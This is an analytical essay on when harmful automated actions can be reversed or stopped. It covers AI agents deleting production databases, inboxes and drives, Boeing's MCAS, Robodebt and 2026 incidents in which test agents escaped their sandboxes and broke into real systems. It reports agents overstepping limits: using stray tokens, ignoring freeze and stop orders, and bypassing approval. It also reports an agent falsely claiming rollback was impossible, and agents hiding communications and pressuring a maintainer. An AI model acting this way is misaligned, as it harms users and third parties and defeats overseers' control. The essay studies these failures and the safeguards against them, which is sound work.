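The best-documented deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The next day its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. By his account, the agent ran into a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at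 PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this, it sent a single command using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

The volume held the live database and also the backups, because Railway stored them together. Crane says all this took nine seconds. He alerted Railway within ten minutes, which is fast, but too late to stop the command.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he did not know it could also delete data. He also says every Railway token had full powers. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Either way, the agent had far more power than its task required. Its written instructions forbade destructive commands, but Railway's servers did not enforce those instructions, so they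 worked only if the model followed them.

More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a message of 27 April in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the database. Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got all its data back, and explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer asks for them. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list the deleted backups among the losses that made reversal impossible. Early reports of a disaster can stay in the record after the facts have changed, so a collection of incidents may make agents' mistakes look more permanent than they were.

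PocketOS was able to recover because it had a copy that the agent's token could not delete. The number of copies matters much less, since one command can delete ten copies that share a volume. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a similar case without an AI agent. An Australian fund managing $124 billion kept its data in more than one Google Cloud region, but this did not protect it when Google deleted the data. The fund recovered because it also kept a backup with another company.

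Wang and colleagues describe another case, in which the user had no such copy. The user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear one project's cache (temporary files that software can recreate), but the agent deleted an entire drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Like the agent at PocketOS, it acted on something far larger than the task required. The outcomes differed because other people had arranged beforehand for a copy of PocketOS's data.

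A copy also has to be available when people need it. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Railway went offline on 20 May 2026, less than a month after rescuing PocketOS's data, because Google Cloud had blocked its account. A blocked copy still exists, but its owner can't use it until somebody restores access.

### Believing that nothing can be done

People can also fail to undo an action because they wrongly believe it is final. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database, despite his order to freeze all changes. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

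If Lemkin had believed the agent, a correctable mistake would have become permanent for no technical reason. The agent had no special knowledge of the recovery tools, yet its answer sounded like a finding. Lemkin told Fortune that in future he would challenge such a statement. Such statements are worth challenging when people make them too. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same kind of command. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support site, an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Two weeks later Railway recovered PocketOS's data. The cases may have differed technically, or "permanent" may have meant that Railway did not normally attempt recovery.

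### A delay before the effect becomes final

Railway already waited 48 hours before destroying a volume that a customer had deleted through its website, and the customer could cancel the deletion during that time. Abdelwahab had explained in an earlier post that the software marks the volume with a deletion time and destroys it only when that time comes. But when a program sent the delete command directly to Railway's servers, as the agent did, Railway destroyed the volume immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent this way.

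In The DAO, by contrast, the attacker could not bypass the waiting period, because it was part of the program that held the ether. A delay, like a trading limit, works only if it covers every way of taking the action.

Delaying permanent deletion takes less of people's attention than approving each deletion. If an agent makes 50 deletions a day and a person needs one minute to check each, approvals take 50 minutes a day. With a delay, nobody has to do anything unless a file turns out to be missing. But the delay uses extra storage. If a company deletes 1% of its data each day, keeping deleted data for two days takes about 2% more space, and keeping it for 30 days takes about 30% more.

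The wait before permanent deletion has to be longer than people take to notice the loss, though. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday and staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed, and a 48-hour recovery window has closed. PocketOS noticed within minutes because its customers depended on the database, but a family might not notice for a year that a folder of old photographs is gone.

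What people can see during the delay also matters. A deletion of this kind normally takes the data away from its users at once and destroys it later, so they notice the loss while somebody can still reverse it. If the effect itself is delayed, people see nothing wrong until it is too late. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who got into the dashboard of an AI trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make the agent send away 55.5 ether, about $106,200. The instructions sat in a queue, but nobody saw them until the ether had gone. This time the ledger was not changed, and it seems very unlikely that thousands of people would agree to change it over so small a sum.

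Delaying an action is harmful when it needs to take effect quickly. Someone who cancels a stolen password wants it to stop working immediately, and someone who asks a company to erase their medical records may not want the company to keep them for another month. These actions need a different protection, such as a second person's approval.

### When the order to stop fails

A delay can also make up for a stop button that doesn't work. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to work on her email and to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox. She saw this at once and repeatedly told it to stop, but she wrote in a post quoted by PC Gamer (2026), "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to the computer it was operating on and end the program. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, according to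 Wang and colleagues.

*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue had first tested the agent on a small "toy" inbox, but that her real inbox was too large for the safeguard she had used there. Ahmed mentions "compaction" as part of the problem. When a conversation grows too long for a model, its software may replace the earlier part with a summary, which can omit an instruction. A small test would not reveal this fault because the conversation stays too short to need a summary.

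In Wiener's terms, Yue was paralysed rather than ataxic. She knew what was happening and what to do about it, but her orders went through the same channel as her original instructions, which the agent was already failing to follow. Ending the program worked because that control was outside the agent's reasoning, where the Singapore companion report recommends placing such controls. If the agent had only been able to move messages to a bin it could not empty, how long she took to stop it would hardly have mattered.

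Stopping an agent doesn't reverse the actions it has already started. Wang and colleagues report that an Australian telecommunications firm's automated system kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Switching it off would not have brought back the technicians who had already left.

### Rollback, staging and late commitment

Databases have long let programs group several changes into a transaction, which stays provisional until the program commits it. If something fails before the commit, the database discards all the changes together. After the commit, it can only make a new change that cancels the old one.

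An agent's work is harder to roll back because it usually involves several systems that don't commit their changes together. When PocketOS restored its database from a three-month-old backup, the database returned to its January state while the other systems still reflected April. New customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected that fixing this would take weeks.

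Restoring a backup also erases the good work done since it was made. With one backup a day, a failure at a random time loses 12 hours of changes on average. More frequent backups reduce the loss but need more storage, and they have to be checked because the latest one may already contain the error. Even the recovery at PocketOS probably created some extra work, because customers had spent the weekend entering new bookings in the older database.

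Staging holds changes back until someone has reviewed them. Railway lets users collect changes to a project, review a list of the differences, and discard any of them before they take effect. After the Lemkin incident, Replit separated development databases from those used by customers, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The agent can't delete anything in that mode, but a person then has to do the work or allow the agent to do it.

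Staging works less well if the agent can avoid it or use somebody else's permissions. Prisma, which makes database software, refuses the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents. This helps, but a command sent directly with a valid token looks the same whether an agent or an ordinary script sent it. At Amazon's cloud division, two people normally had to approve changes to live systems. Wang and colleagues report that in December 2025 a coding agent called Kiro bypassed that rule because it had inherited an engineer's elevated access. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, which took down a service in mainland China for about 13 hours.

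Some actions can't be staged as a group, but people can often choose their order. Suppose an agent arranging a trip has to make cancellable flight and hotel reservations and buy a nonrefundable concert ticket, and each step works 95% of the time. If the agent successfully buys the ticket first, there is a 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% chance that at least one reservation then fails and the ticket is wasted. If it buys the ticket last, that chance is zero, but tickets may sell out while it makes the reservations. Committing late generally carries this kind of risk, which is small when the irreversible step can wait but large when other people are competing for the same thing.

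Abdelwahab summarises Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Wang and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can make an action reversible afterwards, because reversal depends on what the action leaves intact. They are right that people should decide beforehand what an agent may do. But Ethereum's users created a way to return the stolen ether after the theft, and Railway found a copy that Crane didn't know existed. Designers shouldn't rely on such rescues, but it is worth looking for one after an accident.

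### Effects that have left the system

Restoring the database on the Monday did not undo the disruption on the Saturday. Drivers had arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane had spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. The drivers had no dealings with PocketOS or its agent. They might get an apology or some money, but they could not get back the time they had lost.

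Another agent, exploring what it could do in a gym's booking system, removed a different member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place. A gym might in principle put the person back at the top of the list, but if somebody else has already taken the last free place in the class, giving it back means taking it from that person. Wang and colleagues point out that the person harmed, the person who delegated the task and the person who has to repair the damage are often different people. A user may therefore accept a risk of irreversible harm to somebody else.

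Information is even harder to take back, because a copy can spread without changing the original. Wang and colleagues describe an agent at a financial firm that exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a request worded like routine administration. The firm had no approval step, and its log recorded the export only after the data had left. A rollback would not help, because the firm still had every record and the problem was that someone else had them too.

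People can sometimes make disclosed information useless. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored content, including passwords and keys, from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. An owner can replace a leaked key so that it no longer works, but people can't replace their date of birth or medical history. For such data, a check before disclosure is much more useful than any remedy afterwards.

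### Publishing a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights is an irreversible disclosure that an AI developer makes on purpose. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to remove its safeguards. If a company keeps the weights private and lets people use the model over the internet, it can suspend an abusive user, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can delete its own file but not the copies on other people's computers.

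Even a restricted release can become public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download, and Meta could not get the copies back.

The permanence also has advantages. Researchers can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, and a hospital can build a tool on the model without fearing that the developer will withdraw it. Publication also lets many more people look for faults. Careful users will switch to a corrected version, but nobody can force it on someone who wants to keep the dangerous one.

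The value of waiting depends on what the company would learn, as with Arrow and Fisher's undeveloped land. Six months of online use would reveal much about ordinary misuse, but little about what people could do after removing the safeguards. To learn that, the company would have to ask testers to remove the safeguards before publication.

The case for waiting to release a model is weaker if an equally capable one is already public, because the new release then adds little to what an attacker can do. The case is strongest for the first model with a given dangerous ability. Its developer also has the least experience to judge by, since nobody has yet seen what people do with such a model once it can't be withdrawn.

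## Is criticism acted on when it does arrive in time?

Wiener argued that criticism has to keep pace with a machine if it is to prevent a disaster. He hardly discussed what happens to criticism once it arrives, though he didn't claim that timely criticism would be enough. US regulators understood the main fault in the Boeing 737 MAX airliner four months before its second fatal crash. In Australia, Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, ran for more than four years although government lawyers had questioned its legality before it began.

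### Seconds in the cockpit

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157. On both flights a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was pointing far too high, and software called MCAS responded by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single sensor failure could trigger it.

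MCAS could push the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released it, and this repeated until they cut off the motor that moved the tail. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, counts more than 20 activations in about six minutes on the Lion Air flight and four on the Ethiopian one. When investigators simulated this, the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

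Boeing assumed that pilots would need about four seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction. It expected the malfunction to look like a runaway stabiliser, an older fault that every 737 pilot trains for, and guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed four seconds for that fault. An international panel of aviation authorities later found no studies to support the guidance.

Boeing also had evidence against it. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots dealt with the fault in about four seconds with a colleague's help. Another took more than 10 seconds and judged the result "catastrophic", meaning that he would have lost the aircraft. Boeing engineers repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee's staff found no record that anyone had told the FAA. The crews on the two flights had a harder task than either test pilot because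 their control columns were shaking and several alarms were going off. Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to all of this at once.

Wiener was right about speed in the cockpit. The crews needed more time to correct MCAS than they had, and Boeing had certified the aircraft on the assumption that they would respond in time. But people on the ground had much longer. In December 2015, almost three years before the first crash, a Boeing engineer asked the right question, whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When the question came up again in June 2016, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately if the data were faulty. He was wrong, and those at a review meeting a week later decided that Boeing did not need to redesign MCAS.

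### The 132 days between the crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews to treat repeated nose-down movements as a runaway stabiliser. Its head, Stephen Dickson, later wrote to the committee that the FAA had also decided by then that the permanent remedy was to redesign MCAS, but the second crash came 123 days after the directive.

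FAA staff had removed the only mention of MCAS from the draft. According to Dickson, they wanted crews to follow the procedure and not lose time diagnosing MCAS. The argument is reasonable and resembles the lesson of Knight Capital, where staff kept looking for the fault when they could have disconnected the program. But crews had to recognise when to use the procedure. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of a runaway stabiliser, and that the directive should have required training.

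On 3 December the FAA estimated that, even with the directive in force, the fault would cause more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft. The committee's staff give the fleet's life as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45 years and the number of crashes as 15.4.

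The estimate may not have looked like an overwhelming reason to ground the aircraft at the time, because the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and fewer than 400 aircraft were flying. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the estimate implies one crash per 9,350 aircraft-years. From December to July, 390 aircraft would fly about 230 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before the fix was about 1 in 40. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal crashes, so regulators were used to seeing such numbers without grounding anything.

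The estimate's main weakness was the FAA's assumption, reported in AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly within 10 seconds. If only nine out of ten did, the risk would be ten times as high, and the chance of a crash before July would be more than one in five. The FAA did not know that a Boeing test pilot had been slow to respond, but it could have known that two crews had already faced the fault on the same Lion Air aircraft. The first landed safely, and the second crashed the next day. The directive should have improved the odds of a correct response, but there was little evidence that it had raised them from one in two to 99 in 100.

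FAA staff presented the estimate to a review board in Seattle on 11 December. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later said he was not familiar with its details, and the committee could not establish which senior officials had known about it. In January the FAA began its first detailed analysis of MCAS. A February draft found that Boeing had broken no rules, but the FAA never finished it. That month Bahrami described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off".

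Meanwhile, Boeing kept delivering aircraft. The fleet grew by nearly 150 between the crashes, to 387, which made grounding it more expensive each week. This is a small example of the entrenchment Collingridge described. In November, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software fix would take perhaps six weeks.

After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, authorities in China, Britain, France, Australia and several other countries grounded the aircraft within two days. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no data to justify doing so. The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials evidence that the two aircraft had moved in similar ways, and a part from the wreckage that was consistent with MCAS being active. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. It had waited for proof of danger before taking a step that cost money but could be reversed. The other regulators had less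 evidence and took that step because they did not know whether the aircraft was safe.

According to PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* (2019), Dickson declined to call the earlier decision a mistake but admitted that it "did not achieve the result that it needed to achieve". The committee's staff judge the FAA much more harshly. They had the advantage of hindsight, and most 1 in 40 risks don't end in harm. But 1 in 40 is a high risk to accept when a full airliner could be lost, and the estimate was that low only because of an untested assumption.

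### How Robodebt produced false debts

Nobody in the Robodebt case had to react in seconds. The scheme compared the earnings people had reported to Australia's welfare agency with those their employers had reported to the tax office. The agency calculated benefits fortnightly, but the tax office's figures normally covered a whole year. When a recipient did not supply better records, the agency's system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

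Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. She earned nothing while claiming, so she was entitled to the full amount. Averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, which would have reduced each payment by $450. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe $5,850, though she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay, so the false debts fell mainly on people with casual or seasonal jobs, who are also more likely to need benefits.

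Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, as BTW Media points out, but Robodebt changed the scale and who had to find the evidence. Previously, a member of staff usually looked into a mismatch and could require an employer to hand over pay records. Robodebt left recipients to find old payslips or ask past employers for them, and some of the debts went back to 2010–11. A person whose employer had closed might have no way to answer. Automation mattered mainly because it multiplied an old error, as the agency went from about 20,000 checks a year to about 20,000 a week by late 2016.

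Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

### Five years of legal warnings

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that averaging was neither accurate nor lawful as a way to establish these debts. People in a position to know had reached the same view repeatedly while the scheme was being planned and run:

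| Date | Who questioned averaging | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services | The government started the scheme in 2015 without changing the law |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal | The agency accepted his ruling in that case and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | A private law firm, in draft advice to the department | Officials never asked the firm to finalise the advice |
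| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major legal questions | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

Carney reasoned that the law required the government to prove that a person owed money, and that neither an average nor a recipient's failure to disprove the average was proof. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous such rulings by the tribunal and several inquiries by oversight agencies, none of which stopped the scheme.

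A tribunal ruling settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers mostly never saw them. The agency did not appeal. If it had appealed and lost, the higher decision would have been public and much harder to ignore. If one recipient in 100 challenged a debt and all of them won, the agency would still collect from the other 99%.

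Something similar happened at first in the Federal Court. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt there in 2019, the agency recalculated it as zero, which left little for the court to decide. Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful, and the court made orders declaring it unlawful.

### Why timely criticism had so little effect

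The people who understood these faults mostly had no power to stop the system, and the people with that power often had not heard about them. Rosenbacke and colleagues say people need authority and independence to intervene, as well as information and time, and both cases show why. The FAA lets some Boeing employees check Boeing's work on its behalf. At least four of them saw the documents about the slow test pilot, but the committee's staff found no sign that any of them told the FAA. Communication within the FAA was poor too. According to Courthouse News, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about changes to the flight-control system that the engineers certifying the aircraft did not know about.

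Critics can suffer for their independence. Carney ruled against averaging five times and then did not get another term on the tribunal. This does not prove that the government was punishing him, but other members could easily have drawn that conclusion.

In both cases, the harm fell on people with little influence over the decision. Passengers could not consider the FAA's estimate when buying a ticket, because they didn't know it existed. The average Robodebt was a little over $4,000, which is a lot of money for someone on benefits but usually too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Airlines and pilots' unions were better organised and got results faster. Boeing described MCAS to its customers 12 days after the first crash, once many of them had asked.

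The owners also had reasons to doubt their critics. One of Boeing's main aims was to spare airlines the expense of training 737 pilots in a simulator, and admitting that MCAS needed special training would have defeated that aim. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a culture of concealment among the committee's main explanations. Australian ministers had announced large savings from Robodebt and had spoken as if welfare fraud were common. The Royal Commission found that such fraud was minuscule, according to an official summary released by DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs department.

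Some of this may have happened without bad faith. An owner who knows that most past objections were mistaken will tend to dismiss the next one, especially if accepting it would be expensive. The owner therefore shouldn't be the only person who decides whether an objection is good enough. Both owners also refused to stop their system until critics proved it wrong, when they could have paused it until they had shown that it was right. With Robodebt, the law required the reverse.

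A rule made in advance might have helped, as such rules do on stock exchanges. The FAA could have required that any risk estimate above a set level reach its administrator within a week, along with a written reason for not grounding the aircraft. The Australian government could have required the agency either to appeal against a ruling like Carney's or to suspend averaging. Neither rule would have guaranteed the right decision, but somebody with authority would have had to make one and sign it.

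### What money could restore

The government had collected roughly $750 million from about 381,000 people. In May 2020 it announced refunds, and APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records that the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Someone who had paid $3,000 in 2017 and got it back in 2020 recovered most of the financial loss. The refund did not cover the interest on a loan taken out to pay the debt, or restore a flat lost because the rent was late.

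Compensation for the rest came slowly. The government settled a class action in November 2020 for $112 million, or about $280 each if 400,000 people shared it equally. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to the court's approval, after lawyers used evidence from the Royal Commission to reopen the case. That would add almost $1,200 each. Although the Commission's criticism was published in 2023, nearly four years after the scheme ended, it helped victims obtain a much larger settlement than the first.

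Payments could not help everyone affected. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The legal blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes the Commission's conclusion that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Prime Minister Scott Morrison's apology in June 2020 may matter to survivors, but it doesn't give them back the years they spent believing they were in debt or being treated as cheats.

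Boeing's payments show how compensation depends on the influence of those harmed as well as on the harm. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $500 million to the families of the 346 people who had died and $1.77 billion to airlines for their losses, as part of an agreement with the US Department of Justice to settle a criminal charge. The families could also sue, and many reached separate settlements. But airlines can recover lost income in full, whereas no payment can replace the people the families lost.

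Holding individuals responsible took even longer. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, appeared in March 2026, more than six years after Robodebt ended.

### The case for late correction

Critics eventually stopped both systems, without new technology or the overthrow of a government. The Conversation attributes the remedy for Robodebt to a combination of community activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid. Each of these had failed to stop the scheme for years, but they kept producing evidence that later critics could use.

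Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once for each event, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull. The FAA required simulator training and let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. If the FAA's estimate was roughly right, the redesign will prevent about 2,900 deaths, more than eight times the number in the two crashes. Boeing had begun a fix before the second crash, so not all of this benefit came from the grounding. But the grounding gave reviewers time to find several other problems, which a six-week software update would probably have missed.

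The institutions also changed. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the outside reviews that followed and the agency's plan to act on one of them. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Australia's Ombudsman had examined Robodebt in 2017 without settling whether it was lawful, but in 2023 it investigated another method of allocating income to fortnights and found that the method had been unlawful for years. In 2024, Australia replaced its old tribunal with a new one and added a council that can look for problems across many cases, which nobody had done effectively with the rulings against averaging.

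These corrections addressed only some of the failures that had prompted them. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had not replaced four bolts. Nobody died and MCAS was not involved, but the House committee's staff had warned about production pressure at the same factory more than three years earlier.

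## Do warnings come before failures that cannot be corrected?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within three weeks, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported similar incidents. In September, the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had got into one of its health portals. People were still able to respond after all four incidents. They would not be able to respond after a failure on what Yudkowsky and Soares call the first critical try, so it matters whether smaller failures come first and whether anyone acts on them.

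### Four incidents and their dates

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test in which they had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them ran on a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline, but they got onto the internet and left messages for one another on an internal server. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers while looking for help with the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models.

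The Australian case involved a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the site early on 19 June local time (18 June UTC). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

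Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the tests. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the package registry's security system removed it.

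AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. AISI staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to test the models at their most capable. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

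| Incident | Act | Detection | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19 July, making the link on 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | To the government, 10 September; to the public, 23 September | Staff began checking the report on 11 September |
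| Claude models at three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | To the organisations, from 27 July; to the public, 30 July | Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July |
| Agents in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | 4 August | AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert |

Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. This is hard to believe of the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But most of the other dates in the incidents come from the organisations whose conduct is in question.

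### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face knew that somebody's agents were attacking it and contained the attack on its own systems, but it couldn't switch the agents off. They kept working inside OpenAI's network until 19 July and gained full control of a research cluster there. OpenAI could have switched them off at any time but didn't know what they were doing, which made it ataxic in Wiener's comparison. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news item on US congressman Ted Lieu's website, reports that lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill by 10 August, though a better switch would not have helped OpenAI in July.

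OpenAI had earlier signs. In late May, more than six weeks before the breach, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and going online without permission. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought down the server that held the messages. Security staff opened an incident the next day, blocked one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the server, which erased the messages as a side effect. But the people leading this response didn't know about the message board. They allowed the tests to restart, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

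Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. As at Boeing, the people who had seen the problem hadn't reached the people who could stop it. Like Knight Capital after its first accident, OpenAI fixed only the fault it had found.

OpenAI had monitoring software that reads the reasoning its models write down as they work, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. Still, staff would have needed only a small part of that day to stop the tests.

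The Medicare breach took much longer to come to light. OpenAI recorded it within 54 days, after a review covering billions of test and training runs, and took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying OpenAI had taken "way too long". His government's systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he wanted investigators to find out why.

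The agents had started acting against real people up to three days before the alert. AISI's response looks much the fastest because it took an hour, counted from that alert. General security monitoring raised the alert when it detected data leaving through an anonymity network that one agent was using to get round a website's restrictions. Without this monitoring, the agent might have continued for longer. AISI admits that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant.

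Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to notice its earliest incident. Once it started looking, it searched 141,006 test runs and identified all three incidents by the next day. They involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500. The evidence had been in the company's records all along, so the delay came mostly from nobody looking, rather than from the slow understanding Wiener worried about. This problem is more hopeful than his because companies can automate much of the search.

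Companies also learned from each other's mistakes, though not always fast enough. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's public disclosure of 21 July. By 24 July it knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. On 25 July, agents in AISI's tests, most of them running on the same model, began attacking real systems too. Anthropic informed the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Neither its announcement nor AISI's mentions an earlier private warning to AISI. But OpenAI's disclosure was already public, and AISI concedes that it was too slow to reconsider whether agents this capable should have open internet access.

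### What the warnings changed

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

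OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. Its monitoring system is supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. If the alarm is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. People no longer have to understand a problem before stopping it, which is the opposite of the FAA's approach to the 737 MAX. But the two steps can take an hour, about as long as Claude's malicious package was online. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alarms to shut systems down automatically.

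These measures require a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the July breach at $4 million to $15 million.

They did not prevent another escape in September, when an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident, again paused training of its most capable models, and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, but OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

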